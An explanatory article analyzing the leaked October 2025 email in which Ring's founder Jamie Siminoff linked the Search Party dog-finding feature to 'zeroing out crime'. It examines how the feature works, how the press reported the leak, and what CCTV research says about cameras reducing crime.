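# The leaked Ring email on extending Search Party beyond lost dogs

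## Ring, Search Party and the weeks before the leak

Ring, which Amazon owns, makes video doorbells and home security cameras. In September 2025 it announced Search Party, which uses AI to check footage from many owners' outdoor cameras for a reported lost dog. On 18 February 2026 the news site 404 Media published *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*, which quoted parts of an internal email in which Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told staff that the feature was "first for finding dogs". Ten days earlier, a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party had set off a national argument about surveillance. How much the email reveals depends a good deal on what Search Party already did and what Ring had already told the public.

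Siminoff started Ring in his Southern California garage in 2012 and sold it to Amazon in 2018 for a reported $1 billion, according to GeekWire. He left in 2023. Amazon brought him back to run the business in April 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Ring Founder Jamie Siminoff Returns to Lead Amazon's Video Doorbell Business* (2025). He had been back for about six months when he wrote the email. Ring's own releases call him its chief inventor, and many reporters call him its chief executive. Ring had a poor reputation on privacy when he returned. In 2023, Amazon settled with the Federal Trade Commission for $5.8 million over allegations that it had made misleading claims about privacy and had failed to protect customers' video from unauthorized access, according to GeekWire. Amazon disputed the allegations.

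### How a search works

A search begins on Neighbors, Ring's local message board, which people can reach through the Ring app or a separate app. Lost pets were a common topic there long before Search Party, and Amazon counts more than 1 million reports of lost or found pets on it in a single year. The dog's owner writes a post with a photo, and the app offers to start a Search Party. At first only people with Ring cameras could do this. Ring opened it to anyone in the United States on 2 February 2026, the date given in PetLife's *Ring's Search Party Helps Reunite More Than One Lost Dog a Day*.

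Ring's software then compares the missing dog with dogs in other people's recordings. The comparison uses breed, size, fur pattern, markings, and the time and place of the escape, according to the technology journalist David Pogue in *The Ring Super Bowl Ad*, an interview with Siminoff. The search covers outdoor cameras around the pet owner's home and cannot start anywhere else. Ring's page *Be a hero in your neighborhood* presents this limit as a protection against misuse and states that Search Party does not use AI to identify pet owners or other people.

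According to Ring, Search Party works on saved videos at this step, so a camera with no saved history has nothing to contribute. The analysis runs in Ring's cloud, in essentially the same way as the existing alerts for a person, a vehicle or a package at the door, but somebody else's post triggers it. Some descriptions, including Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* (2026), suggest something broader, roughly a live feed that pools every camera on the street.

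When the software finds a likely match, it alerts the owner of the camera that recorded it and anyone with shared access to that camera. The alert shows the photo of the missing dog beside the clip. The camera's owner can ignore the alert, call the dog's owner, or share the clip, which appears as a comment under the original post. The search ends after a few hours unless the dog's owner confirms that the dog is still missing. In a case that Amazon publicizes, a dog called Nyx dug under a fence in Wichita, Kansas. A neighbor shared a video of him, which was his owner's only lead, and the owner found him within 15 minutes.

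Search Party analyzes footage before any of it is shared, and the owner's permission works differently for each step. Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* describes the analysis as an automatic scan of every available Ring camera in the neighborhood, with no request for permission each time. A clip goes to the neighbor only after the owner agrees to share that clip. Ring's assurances that customers are in control are mostly about sharing, while much of the criticism is about the scan.

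### On by default, and since when

Every Ring doorbell and outdoor camera can take part in Search Party, but indoor cameras cannot. The Stick Up Cam and the Outdoor Cam count only if the owner has set the install type to "Outdoor", according to Tom's Guide's *Ring's new Search Party feature can help you find your lost dog*. The camera's owner also needs a paid subscription, which starts at about $5 a month, because the search uses saved video. The dog's owner pays nothing. Search Party was at first available only in the United States. In September 2026, *Ring's new feature helps neighbours share local alerts and safety updates* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that Ring would bring it and Neighbors to the United Kingdom that October.

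Search Party is enabled by default on eligible cameras. The Verge reported this within days of the announcement in *Ring's new Search Party feature is on by default* (2025). Siminoff had just emailed customers that the feature would reach outdoor cameras in November and that they could always switch it off. The Verge's reviewer found that all of her own cameras were already set to take part.

Her objection was about consent more than privacy. Ring's cloud already analyzed her video for packages at her request, but she had never agreed to have it searched for dogs. She accepted that turning the feature on by default would make it much more effective, and she left it on at her own house, but she still thought Ring should have asked.

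To turn Search Party off, an owner opens the menu in the Ring app, taps Control Center and then Search Party, and disables "Search for Lost Pets". The search for fires has a separate switch, "Natural Hazards (Fire Watch)". Owners can also set either switch for each camera individually. Engadget found the procedure fairly easy, but the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), in a letter to Siminoff after the leak, counted six steps and called the opt-out design confusing. He also raised the problem that the cameras record people who do not own them and so cannot opt out, however simple the menu is.

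News reports disagree about when Search Party launched. Biometric Update's *Ring expands Search Party function from lost dogs to broader surveillance* puts the launch in September 2025, and 404 Media puts it in October. Separating the announcement from the rollout resolves most of the conflict. Ring presented Search Party at Amazon's product event on 30 September, which Digital Camera World's *Ring's new doorbells and security cameras now go up to 4K* covered. The setting was visible in customers' apps in the first days of October, but the rollout was due in November. Ring's 10 October recap, *ICYMI* (2025), added to the confusion by describing the reuniting of lost dogs with their families in the present tense, weeks before the promised start.

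Siminoff wrote the leaked email in early October, after Search Party was announced but, according to the timetable he gave customers, before its rollout began.

### Fire Watch

Before the leak, Ring had already announced one use of Search Party unrelated to pets. Fire Watch looks for signs of nearby fire, and its switch is under Search Party in the app. Ring (2026) announced it with Watch Duty, a nonprofit that monitors and reports wildfires, on 6 January, a year after the Los Angeles fires.

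A Fire Watch search starts when Watch Duty identifies a fire and sends Ring its location, not when a neighbor posts about it. Ring then draws a search area around the fire and sends a phone alert to Ring users inside it. If they subscribe, their outdoor cameras begin looking for smoke and flames, and the app notifies them if the software detects possible smoke or flames. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* warns that the software can miss real fires and report ones that do not exist.

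Sharing also works differently. A camera owner can choose to send Watch Duty a series of still images, along with the camera's location and any sign of fire the AI has detected. Sharing lasts 24 hours unless the owner extends it. The images can go to first responders, and Watch Duty may put them on its public map, whereas a clip of a lost dog goes to the neighbors. The owner has to agree again for each fire, and the monitoring stops once the fire no longer threatens the area.

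Ring also announced Fire Watch well before launching it. In the January release, Ring promised a spring rollout, and KSL's *Ring's newest feature seeks to address an ongoing threat in Utah* (2026) covered the nationwide expansion more than two months later. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Ring Fire Watch rollout draws wildfire protection scrutiny* (2026) reports that Ring told Forbes the rollout began in early March and that Fire Watch was active during more than 100 fires in its first weeks. When the email leaked on 18 February, the extension to fires was public and its switch was in the app, but the general rollout had not begun.

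Six weeks before the leak, Ring had said in a press release that its cameras would also look for smoke, through a feature called Fire Watch, so the plan to go beyond dogs is hard to call a secret in itself. Fire Watch is weak evidence about whether Ring planned to search for people, though, because it looks for any smoke. Searching for one particular dog is closer to searching for one particular person.

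### How many dogs

Amazon says Search Party has helped bring home more than one dog a day since launch. Company executives have made the same claim with their own figures. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said 99 dogs in 90 days, as quoted by Engadget, and Siminoff told Pogue in an interview that it was over 100 in the first 90 days.

Critics compared the 99 dogs found in 90 days with the roughly 10 million pets that go missing in the United States each year, a figure used in the Super Bowl advertisement. At that rate, Search Party would find about 400 dogs a year, or 0.004 percent of the missing pets. Engadget rounded this to a success rate of about 0.005 percent. Family Handyman assumed a more generous three dogs a day and got about 0.01 percent. To find 1 percent of the missing pets, Search Party would have to find 274 a day.

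The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't give a success rate, because most of those 10 million animals never had a Search Party looking for them. The total covers all pets, while the feature handles only dogs, and for its first months only Ring camera owners could begin a search. A success rate would divide the number of dogs found by the number of searches people started. A hundred dogs found would be remarkable from 300 searches but not from 50,000, and the figures Ring and Amazon were quoting in February did not include the number of searches.

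Those figures also don't show how many of the dogs would have come home anyway, or how many alerts showed the wrong dog. They do indicate that the feature works at least some of the time, and that in its first months it worked on a small scale. That scale is relevant to claims by both Ring and its critics about what the network can do.

### The Super Bowl advertisement

Ring advertised Search Party during the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, in a 30-second spot that Pogue says cost $8 million. Siminoff did the voice-over, and the dog was his own. He explained that posting one photo in the app makes outdoor cameras look for a match, and on screen a box closed around the missing dog with the words "Milo Match", according to 404 Media's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet*. Halfway through, an animation showed beams spreading from a neighborhood's houses. Siminoff told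 Pogue that he would now change that part to explain that a Ring customer gets an alert and chooses whether to respond.

Many viewers saw a surveillance network. "This is definitely not about dogs—this is about mass surveillance," wrote Senator Ed Markey. The digital rights group EFF called the advertisement a preview of streets where consumer cameras could identify and track anything, including people, and some owners filmed themselves smashing their Ring cameras. Siminoff told Pogue that the September announcement had drawn no pushback, which was wrong, since The Verge had objected to the default in the first week. He also thought people were overreacting because they did not know how the feature worked. That view had some basis, because some of the anger assumed that Ring footage was already flowing to Flock Safety, a maker of license plate cameras for police. Search Party had nothing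 to do with Flock, as the Associated Press pointed out in Fortune's *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (2026), and Ring cancelled its planned partnership with the company that same week. But EFF was worried about what the same cameras might look for next, and a better explanation of how dog alerts work does not settle that.

### Timeline, September 2025 to February 2026

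| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Ring announces Search Party at Amazon's product event | Digital Camera World |
| Early October 2025 | Siminoff tells customers that the rollout will come in November; owners find the setting already on | The Verge |
| Early October 2025 | Siminoff sends all Ring staff the email that later leaks | 404 Media |
| October 2025 | Flock Safety announces a partnership with Ring | Krishnamoorthi |
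| November 2025 | Search Party is due to reach outdoor cameras in the United States | The Verge |
| 6 January 2026 | Ring announces Fire Watch | Ring |
| 2 February 2026 | Ring lets people without its cameras start a Search Party | PetLife |
| 8 February 2026 | The Super Bowl advertisement airs | Pogue |
| 12 February 2026 | Ring cancels the Flock partnership | Krishnamoorthi |
| 18 February 2026 | 404 Media publishes parts of the October email | 404 Media |

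## The October 2025 email: its words and what they show

Siminoff sent the email to all Ring employees in early October 2025, and 404 Media obtained and quoted from it four months later. Ring confirmed that he wrote it, as Tuohy reported in the Verge article *Ring's AI-powered Search Party won't stop at finding lost dogs* (2026).

Only excerpts of the email are public. News outlets quote a five-sentence passage of about a hundred words, and Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* (2026) adds part of the closing line. The excerpts don't include the subject line, the opening, or any explanation of the broader phrases.

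The printed versions of the passage differ by one word. Siminoff calls the recent launches "the most innovative" in Tuohy's version, but "the most innovation" in the versions from Biometric Update and The Daily Beast's *Leaked Email Shows Dystopian Plan for Ring 'Search Party' Feature*. "Innovation" is probably right, since his next sentence is about quantity as well as quality, but the difference is unimportant.

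It is also unclear how confidential Siminoff meant the email to be. TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'* quotes a Ring spokesperson as saying that he "writes these emails knowing they may be shared externally". An executive who expects a leak has good reason to keep sensitive plans out of an all-staff message, so if the spokesperson was right, not finding a hidden scheme in the email tells us little about whether one existed.

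### The published sentences

Siminoff begins the passage by calling "this" "by far the most innovation that we have launched" in Ring's history. The excerpt doesn't show what "this" refers to, but he probably meant the whole autumn lineup, since "the most innovation" suggests more than a single feature. A few days earlier, Amazon had presented Ring's first 4K cameras, new 2K models, an AI assistant that talks to visitors at the door, Search Party, and Familiar Faces, a face recognition feature that names people the owner has labelled when they appear on that owner's camera. Ring made a similar claim to customers that month, calling all this its "biggest lineup of products to date" in a public recap on 10 October.

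He then wrote that he believed "the foundation we created with Search Party, first for finding dogs" would become "one of the most important pieces of tech and innovation" for achieving Ring's mission. The prediction is about the foundation, not the dog search itself, and he doesn't define the foundation in the published lines. He may have meant the whole system for searching many owners' recordings or only the software that matches a photo to a moving animal, two readings that would lead to rather different products.

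The phrase "first for finding dogs" proves little on its own, because an employee who read the email in October could reasonably have taken "first" to mean dogs before cats. Amazon had already said in the September announcement that dogs would be "followed by cats and other pets". *After Search Party backlash, Ring is still avoiding the bigger questions* (Tuohy, 2026) reports that Siminoff was still describing cats as the next step when he spoke to The New York Times in February 2026.

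Finding cats does not explain the next sentence, though, in which Siminoff told his staff that they could now "see a future where we are able to zero out crime in neighborhoods". In her report on the leak, Tuohy pointed out that dogs and wildfires do not cause crime, and asked what exactly would help Ring zero it out. Her question is fair, and the excerpts contain no answer to it.

The sentence about crime doesn't mention Search Party. The connection comes from the sentence before, and Siminoff very likely intended readers to make it. Still, he described what Ring would be able to do in the future, without assigning the job to a particular feature. The email's most quoted words were also close to what he had said publicly that October, when he told The Verge that AI could help his cameras zero out crime.

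"Our mission" in the previous sentence supports the same reading. Ring usually says publicly that it exists to make neighborhoods safer. When Amazon bought the company in 2018, Siminoff more bluntly described its mission as "to reduce crime in neighborhoods", in a statement that Engadget quotes.

Siminoff acknowledged at the end of the passage that most of the work lay ahead, writing that there were "so many things to do to get there". But he was also excited that Ring had the chance, for the first time, to "fully complete what we started". He presumably meant Ring's campaign against neighborhood crime, which began years before Search Party.

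Engadget's fragment comes from the end of the message. Siminoff wrote that he couldn't "wait to show everyone else all the exciting things we are building", and he expected to do so "over the years to come". This is the only reference in the excerpts to unreleased work in progress. "Everyone else" may mean that his staff had already seen some of it. But a camera company always has products in development, and the fragment doesn't indicate what these were or whether any of them used Search Party.

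### A search for people, other features, or the old mission

Some people have read the passage as a plan to search for people, others as a plan for different features built on the same technology, and others as a restatement of Ring's old mission.

Critics who see a plan to search for people start from the word "first". As TechRadar explains their reasoning, "first" implies that something else will follow, and because dogs don't commit crimes, a tool for eliminating crime would have to look for people. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because software that searches many cameras could also help against crime by looking for a stolen bicycle or a getaway car. Most of the critics would dislike a search for cars almost as much, since finding a car often means finding its driver, but it would still be a different product from a search for one particular person across cameras that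 belong to many owners.

Ring's history supports this reading better than the email's wording does. In November 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported on internal Ring documents that described neighborhood "watch lists" based on face recognition and a feature called "proactive suspect matching". A source at Ring said the matching feature was meant to combine videos into a profile of a suspect who had targeted several homes in one neighborhood, which is close to a person search. A Ring spokesperson replied that the features were "not in development or in use". Amazon had conceded that month that it had considered face recognition for Ring but not released it.

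So people at Ring had worked on the idea about six years before Siminoff wrote the October email. The older documents were written proposals that named the features, and one included a mockup of a phone screen showing a man walking past a garage, with a button for alerting the neighbors. The published parts of the October email contain nothing comparable. Even with proposals that specific, Ring denied in 2019 that it was building the features.

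Siminoff came closest to describing a person search in an interview with Pogue in the days before the leak. He said he had toyed with a feature like Search Party for missing children and for people with dementia who wander off. Camera owners would choose whether to send sightings to the family, as they do for dogs. Such a feature would search for particular people, though they would be missing people and not suspects. "We are not at all actively working on it," he said, adding that Ring would first have to think about unintended consequences. The interview shows that he had considered such a search by February 2026, but not that he had it in mind when he wrote to his staff four months earlier.

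Ring also issued a denial much nearer the time of the email. In the autumn of 2025, EFF asked whether Ring would be technically able, if police compelled it, to identify every camera that had detected a particular person's face. EFF said this seemed very similar to Search Party, except for humans. In a reply posted in November, Ring (2025) answered "No." Ring has an obvious interest in giving that answer, but the question was specific and the answer direct. It counts against a person search having already existed when Siminoff wrote the email, although it doesn't show what Ring hoped to build later.

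The idea that Siminoff had other features in mind fits his wording best. He presented the foundation, rather than the dog search, as what would matter, which suggests that other features would be built on it. He also wrote that much remained to be done and that Ring was building things it had not yet shown. Ring's account partly supports this reading, since the spokesperson told TechRadar that Siminoff was speaking about the "long-term potential" of features and technologies "working together to support safer communities".

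This reading is only partly reassuring, because a person search could be one of those other features. Engadget suggested that Familiar Faces might be among the things Siminoff was looking forward to, and that combining it with Search Party's many cameras would make a powerful tool for finding individuals. That is Engadget's speculation, and Siminoff wrote nothing of the sort in the published lines. They don't exclude a search for people, but they give no sign that Ring had chosen to build one.

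The way Siminoff has always written to his staff supports the view that he was only restating Ring's mission. On 17 March 2016 he sent the whole company an email with the subject line "Going to war", which The Intercept (2019) later obtained. It promised every employee a free camouflage-print T-shirt. "We are going to war with anyone that wants to harm a neighborhood," he wrote, and he warned the "dirtbag criminals" who steal packages that their time was numbered. He later called this Ring War I. A third Ring War, in November 2017, was against the alarm company ADT. A future with zero crime is fairly ordinary language for him, and it would be a mistake to read it as a specification.

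But this explanation leaves out Siminoff's choice of product. Ring had just announced a long list of products, and he could have written about another one, such as 4K video, but he chose Search Party's foundation as the thing that would unlock the mission. He seems to have believed that searching across many owners' cameras was new and valuable for Ring's work on crime. That belief is informative even if Ring had no project to act on it yet.

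His talk of fighting crime has also accompanied real products before, which weakens the defense that he says this sort of thing all the time. The same report in The Intercept described a portal that Ring had built for police, where officers could choose an area on a map and ask camera owners there for footage. In a video apparently made for police departments, the narrator said that future versions would allow "suspicious activity detection and person recognition".

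According to the published excerpts, Siminoff expected the technology behind Search Party to become important in Ring's fight against crime, through features he did not describe. He tied this ambition to a specific technology, so it is more than a slogan, but the excerpts do not set out a product plan. They name no product other than Search Party and give no launch date, budget or team. Their only hint of a schedule is "the years to come". The words "face", "person", "suspect" and "police" do not appear. The unpublished parts of the email may contain some of this, so its absence from these hundred words does not clear Ring, but it does limit what anyone can claim to know from them.

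### From the text to the headlines

404 Media cautiously wrote in its headline that the email "suggests" Ring plans to expand Search Party beyond dogs. Taken literally, this was already public, because Ring had announced a search for other pets in September and one for fires in January. But after ten days of argument about the Super Bowl advertisement, many readers would have understood "beyond dogs" to mean "to people", and the headline doesn't rule out that reading.

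The article goes further than the headline, reporting that Siminoff told staff Search Party "or features like it would be expanded to" zero out crime. The words about crime are Siminoff's, but "would be expanded" is 404 Media's paraphrase. It implies that Ring had decided on the expansion, whereas in the published sentences Siminoff says that people could now see such a future. Those sentences do not support the paraphrase, though the reporter had the email and unpublished lines may. 404 Media's later podcast episode about the leak, *Ring Is Just Getting Started*, is closer to the email in saying that the feature "is only starting with finding lost dogs".

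The paraphrase then spread without the sentences it came from. In his letter of 26 February, Krishnamoorthi told Siminoff that he had "reportedly" said the feature or similar ones "would be expanded" to zero out crime. Krishnamoorthi was right to include "reportedly", but he was quoting a journalist's summary, not the email. The Daily Beast wrote that Search Party "could be used" for this purpose, which is closer to what Siminoff wrote, although its headline used the phrase "Dystopian Plan".

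Some outlets claimed much more than the text can support. The clearest case is 9to5Mac's *Leaked email proves Ring intended to use surveillance feature for people*, which called the expansion to people a "firm plan". The sentences it quoted as proof, directly below that claim, do not mention people as something to search for. The article also relied on Ring's admission that the email was genuine, but Ring had confirmed who wrote the email, not 9to5Mac's interpretation of it.

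Biometric Update wrote in its headline that Ring "expands" Search Party to "broader surveillance", as if this had already happened. The article itself was about right in describing the email as "suggesting the company sees potential uses far beyond tracking animals". Notebookcheck wrote that the system "is designed to" eradicate crime in a neighborhood completely, but Siminoff was describing a future that still needed a lot of work.

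The most extreme version was The Blaze's *Leaked founder email says the quiet part out loud* (2026), which claimed that Ring "was built to spy on your neighborhood" and that "we know this for a fact now". One paragraph later, The Blaze acknowledged that it was "reading between the lines". An email about a feature that Ring announced in 2025 is weak evidence of why Siminoff started the company in 2012.

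*Reduce crime to zero*, from the German site heise online, repeated an earlier warning from 404 Media that the function could be turned against suspected criminals, undocumented immigrants or anyone residents consider suspicious. It said the email "seems to confirm" this, though Siminoff mentions none of those groups in the published lines. The article's English version puts "initially for dogs" in quotation marks, apparently because a translator turned the German version of his phrase back into English. The wording keeps his meaning, but the American reports are a better source for quotations.

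The Independent made a more consequential mistake when it reported that Siminoff referred "in the same message" to the hunt for the killer of Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist shot in September 2025. Engadget and The Daily Beast attribute that remark to a separate email about police requests for footage. Merging the two messages puts a manhunt into the Search Party email, whose published passage mentions no human target.

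Engadget handled the uncertainty best. It used "could be" in its headline and told readers that the message was "just an email" that "doesn't necessarily indicate a plan by the company". It also called Search Party a "creepy surveillance tool", so its caution did not come from sympathy for Ring.

Android Authority published two pieces on 19 February. The earlier one, *Leaked email suggests Ring's camera network could drift into Big Brother territory* (2026), had a hedged headline but presented zero crime as the network's "ultimate goal", a phrase Siminoff did not use in the excerpts. The other, *Ring pushes back after 'zero out crime' email sparks privacy fears* (2026), exaggerated in Ring's favor by telling readers that Ring "insists its Search Party feature isn't going to expand into human surveillance".

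Ring's quoted statements do not go that far, because they describe only the present. Its spokesperson said that Search Party for Dogs "does not process human biometrics or track people" and that no single feature is designed to zero out crime. TechRadar also claimed more than its quotation supported when it wrote that features like Search Party "aren't designed to be broadened to identify other subjects", since the quotation that followed was only about how the dog search currently works. A reader who saw only these two reports could easily believe that Ring had ruled out a search for people, which its spokesperson had not done.

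## The claim that AI cameras could nearly end neighborhood crime

The line about zeroing out crime drew most of the attention when the email leaked, but Siminoff had already made a bolder claim in October 2025. He told The Verge's Tuohy that, with enough technology and AI, Ring could get "very close to zero out crime" in "most normal, average neighborhoods". PetaPixel's *Ring CEO Claims AI-Powered Cameras Can Eliminate Most Crime* quotes his timetable as "12 to 24 months… maybe even within a year".

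He conceded in the same interview that "you'll never stop crime a hundred percent" because some crimes are impossible to stop. The Verge's headline kept the word "almost" but used only the shortest deadline, 12 months. The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *The Verge Delivers a Bad Article About Amazon's Ring*, objected to putting the claim in a headline at all and called the qualifications an "escape hatch" for when somebody checked the forecast a year later.

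That year ended in October 2026, and the 24-month version runs until October 2027. Neither prediction is easy to check, because Siminoff didn't define an average neighborhood, the right amount of technology, or what counts as close to zero. Small neighborhoods also reach zero by luck, with or without cameras. About one in 50 American homes is broken into each year, according to Consumers' Checkbook. At that rate, a street of 50 homes has a better than one in three chance of having no burglaries in a given year.

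Siminoff's ambition to nearly end neighborhood crime with AI cameras was public before the leak. In the email, he explicitly linked it to Search Party for his own staff. In public he had used the dog search mostly as an illustration, telling The Verge's Decoder podcast in November 2025 that it was a good way to see "how these cameras come together for good in the neighborhood". The email made a stronger claim for the technology, although an attentive listener could have guessed at the connection three months before the leak.

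### How the cameras would do it

Siminoff explained his reasoning at most length on that podcast, when its host interviewed him for *Ring's Jamie Siminoff thinks AI can reduce crime* (Patel, 2025). He began by putting an "asterisk" on the October claim, saying he had meant neighborhoods with all of Ring's different products. He also called zero crime "a good goal to have", which is much weaker than a forecast for the next two years.

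Siminoff asked Patel to imagine a neighborhood with unlimited money, where every house has security guards who have worked there for 10 or 20 years and know the family and everyone who comes and goes. Private security also covers the whole neighborhood, and when a dog gets lost, the guards call each other and quickly find it. In this analogy, AI would give a neighborhood's cameras something like the guards' knowledge. Patel suggested that such a neighborhood "might suck". Siminoff accepted this as a fair challenge, but answered that crime there would not be profitable, and that many people live in places where children have to lock themselves in after school.

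Siminoff wanted to start with the alerts. Owners soon learn to ignore a camera that reports every movement, and nobody with eight cameras can review everything they record. He wanted the AI to send few alerts, and only about things that were unusual for that house or street. Neighbors would also learn what was happening around them, and each could decide whether to get involved, as they do with dog alerts. Someone might then come outside, or lights might come on. He expected many small measures like these to add up, with a person making each decision.

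His strongest example was the "knock-knock burglar", who knocks on doors at three in the afternoon until he finds an empty house. The original Ring doorbell let an owner answer from anywhere, so an empty house seemed occupied. This is a plausible way to prevent a burglary, and it doesn't depend on knowing who is at the door.

Much of the rest doesn't require identifying anyone either. Software can notice somebody trying car doors at night, or switch on a light. Matching a human guard would require more, because a guard who has worked at a house for 20 years can tell the cleaner from a stranger. A camera could do some of this using times and patterns of movement, but to do it reliably it would have to recognize regular visitors. Familiar Faces does this on one owner's camera, and Siminoff gave the example of not wanting an alert when his wife comes home. He described the feature as "not connected".

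Cameras at different houses could cooperate with or without following a person from one house to the next. The software could warn neighbors that somebody has tried the back door at number 12 without recognizing him. To add that the same man is now at number 20, it would have to match him between two owners' cameras by his face, clothing or some other feature. Siminoff did not say which kind of warning he meant. Patel asked whether he would go as far as cameras that identify a criminal by face and tell the police. Siminoff replied that he didn't think "you have to go as far as that real time stuff", and that it was "certainly" not what Ring was building.

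If he meant that, he was predicting that neighborhood crime would nearly end even without the step that worries privacy advocates most. That reading is reassuring about Ring's intentions, but it makes the prediction harder to believe, because what remains is mostly better alerts, lights and watchful neighbors.

He was also too relaxed about mistakes. When Patel brought up AI systems that report things that aren't there, Siminoff said that a false report of a deer in the living room would just send the owner to check. But one about a suspicious stranger may send a neighbor out to confront an innocent person. Pixel Envy cites a 2022 paper by Dan Calacci and colleagues which found that race was a factor in reports of suspicious behavior on Neighbors, so leaving the decision to a person doesn't remove the problem.

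### Ring's early trials

Ring has claimed since its first years that its devices greatly reduce crime, based mainly on two trials. MIT Technology Review's *Video doorbell firm Ring says its devices slash crime* (2018) examined both.

In 2015 Ring installed about 40 free doorbells in Wilshire Park, a Los Angeles neighborhood, covering roughly a tenth of the homes. It later announced that burglaries had fallen 55 percent in six months compared with the surrounding neighborhoods. A police captain repeated the figure to a local broadcaster, and Ring added that no resident with one of its doorbells had reported a burglary, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Video Doorbells Help Thwart Burglaries in Los Angeles Neighborhood*. At the national rate, 40 homes would average fewer than one burglary in six months even without the doorbells.

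The Los Angeles police then found in their own ten-month analysis that burglaries had fallen 21 percent from the year before. They adjusted the figure to 42 percent because burglaries had risen nearby. MIT Technology Review could not reproduce either result. In the public data, burglaries rose over both periods in the three districts with the doorbells, although those districts may not match the trial area exactly. Ring would not share its data. In 2017 Wilshire Park had more burglaries than in any of the previous seven years.

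For its second, larger trial, Ring donated more than 500 doorbells and cameras in early 2018 to homes in two neighborhoods of Newark, New Jersey. Ring reported that burglaries there from April to July were down more than 50 percent from a year earlier. But burglaries were falling across Newark, by up to 65 percent in some places without the donated cameras. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop was due to Ring's devices.

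West Valley City, Utah, ran a better test without Ring's involvement. From September 2017 to August 2018, it gave doorbells to about a tenth of the households in an area of 764 homes and used a neighboring area of 754 homes for comparison. Burglaries fell 41 percent in the area with the doorbells and 50 percent in the comparison area. If the city had tracked only the first area, the 41 percent drop could easily have been credited to the doorbells. The test doesn't show that doorbells increase burglary, because the areas were small and next to each other. Ring also offered discounts in both, so some homes in the comparison area may have had doorbells too.

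Later reporting also found little evidence that Ring cameras reduce crime. According to Techdirt's *Ring Continues To Insist Its Cameras Reduce Crime* (2020), CNET compared monthly thefts for a year before and a year after three police departments became early Ring partners and found minimal impact. Scientific American's *Do Video Doorbells Really Prevent Crime?* cites the paper by Calacci and colleagues as evidence that the cameras may have little or no effect in Los Angeles. The researchers collected about 850,000 Neighbors posts from across the country and found no significant correlation between posting rates in Los Angeles and actual crime there in 2019. But posting rates are a poor measure of camera ownership, and a correlation from a single year cannot show whether cameras prevented crime.

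### Forty years of public cameras

Research on cameras in public places is far better. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades, most of them British or American. Each measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a comparison area that did not.

Their main result was a relative effect size of 1.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.22. Researchers calculate this by dividing crime before the cameras by crime after them, doing the same for the comparison area, and dividing the first ratio by the second. A value of 1 would mean no effect, and 1.14 means that crime was about 88 percent (1/1.14) of the level expected from the trend in the comparison area. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* reports this as a 13 percent fall. Gaffney,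 Jolliffe and White (2023) use a different conversion in *CCTV Toolkit technical report* and get 10 percent.

The effect varied a lot by place and type of crime. Crime fell 37 percent in car parks but 12 percent in the 16 studies of residential areas. Property crime fell 14 percent, while violent crime didn't change significantly. Only six of the 50 studies that checked whether crime had moved nearby found that it had.

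Some reviews give higher figures. A 2017 review by Alexandrie, listed in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, covered seven randomized or natural experiments, which are stronger designs, and reported reductions of 24 to 28 percent in public streets and urban subway stations. Gaffney and colleagues rated the 76-study review "low" on a standard quality checklist and noted that it had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual studies. So the 13 percent figure is uncertain, and the true figure for a particular kind of street could well be higher.

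The finding most favorable to Siminoff is that schemes in which people watched the cameras live reduced crime by 15 percent, while schemes that only recorded had no significant effect. An ordinary doorbell camera is closer to a recording-only scheme, because usually nobody is watching. If AI can monitor these cameras all the time and alert a person when it matters, it might make them effective too.

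This is a reasonable hope, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to. None of the British evaluations involved a system known to be unmonitored, and cameras worked better in Britain than elsewhere, so the country may explain part of the difference. Someone also has to respond to what the cameras show. In an older evaluation of 13 English projects, which Gaffney and colleagues summarize, control room staff often had no direct line to the police, so when they saw a crime in progress they could only call the emergency number like anyone else. A Ring owner who gets an accurate alert while on holiday has the same problem.

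### One hundred burglaries

Suppose a neighborhood has 100 burglaries a year. At the national burglary rate, it would have about 5,000 homes. The table applies each effect to those 100 burglaries, treating effects on crime in general as if they held for burglary.

| Effect applied | Burglaries left | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that only record: 2 percent, not significant | 98 | Gaffney and colleagues |
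| Cameras in residential areas: 12 percent | 88 | College of Policing |
| Cameras against property crime: 14 percent | 86 | College of Policing |
| Cameras with live monitoring: 15 percent | 85 | College of Policing |
| Alexandrie's higher figure: 28 percent | 72 | Center for Problem-Oriented Policing |
| Cameras combined with several other measures: 34 percent | 66 | College of Policing |
| Ring's own claim for Los Angeles: 55 percent | 45 | MIT Technology Review |

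If "very close to zero" means five burglaries, cameras would have to prevent 95 of the 100, almost seven times the measured effect on property crime. Even if the disputed Los Angeles figure is right, 45 households would still be burgled. Cameras are also not obviously the best tool. According to the College of Policing's *Interventions for situational crime prevention*, locked gates across the alleys behind older British terraced houses cut burglary by an average of 43 percent, which would leave 57 of the 100 burglaries.

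These studies can't rule out a much larger effect from AI, because the evaluations ended in 2017 and tested nothing like the system Siminoff described. But to nearly end neighborhood crime, that system would need a far larger effect than researchers have measured, and Siminoff offered no trial of his own to suggest it would have one.

### Solving crimes after they happen

Cameras can also help police find an offender afterwards. Siminoff made this argument in March 2026 with his other prominent example, the kidnapping of Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of a television host, from her home in Tucson. *Ring CEO Jamie Siminoff believes if people had more cameras* (Gioino and Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that with more cameras on the house "we might, you know, have solved" the case. Her Google Nest camera had recorded a masked, armed person, and he was probably right that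 the video was some of the best evidence available. But the camera did not prevent the kidnapping. The person saw it, tampered with it and covered the lens with foliage.

Solving crimes does not by itself bring crime to zero. If video solved 20 of 100 burglaries in a year, all 100 would still have happened. Any reduction would have to come later, because burglars were in prison or others had become afraid of getting caught.

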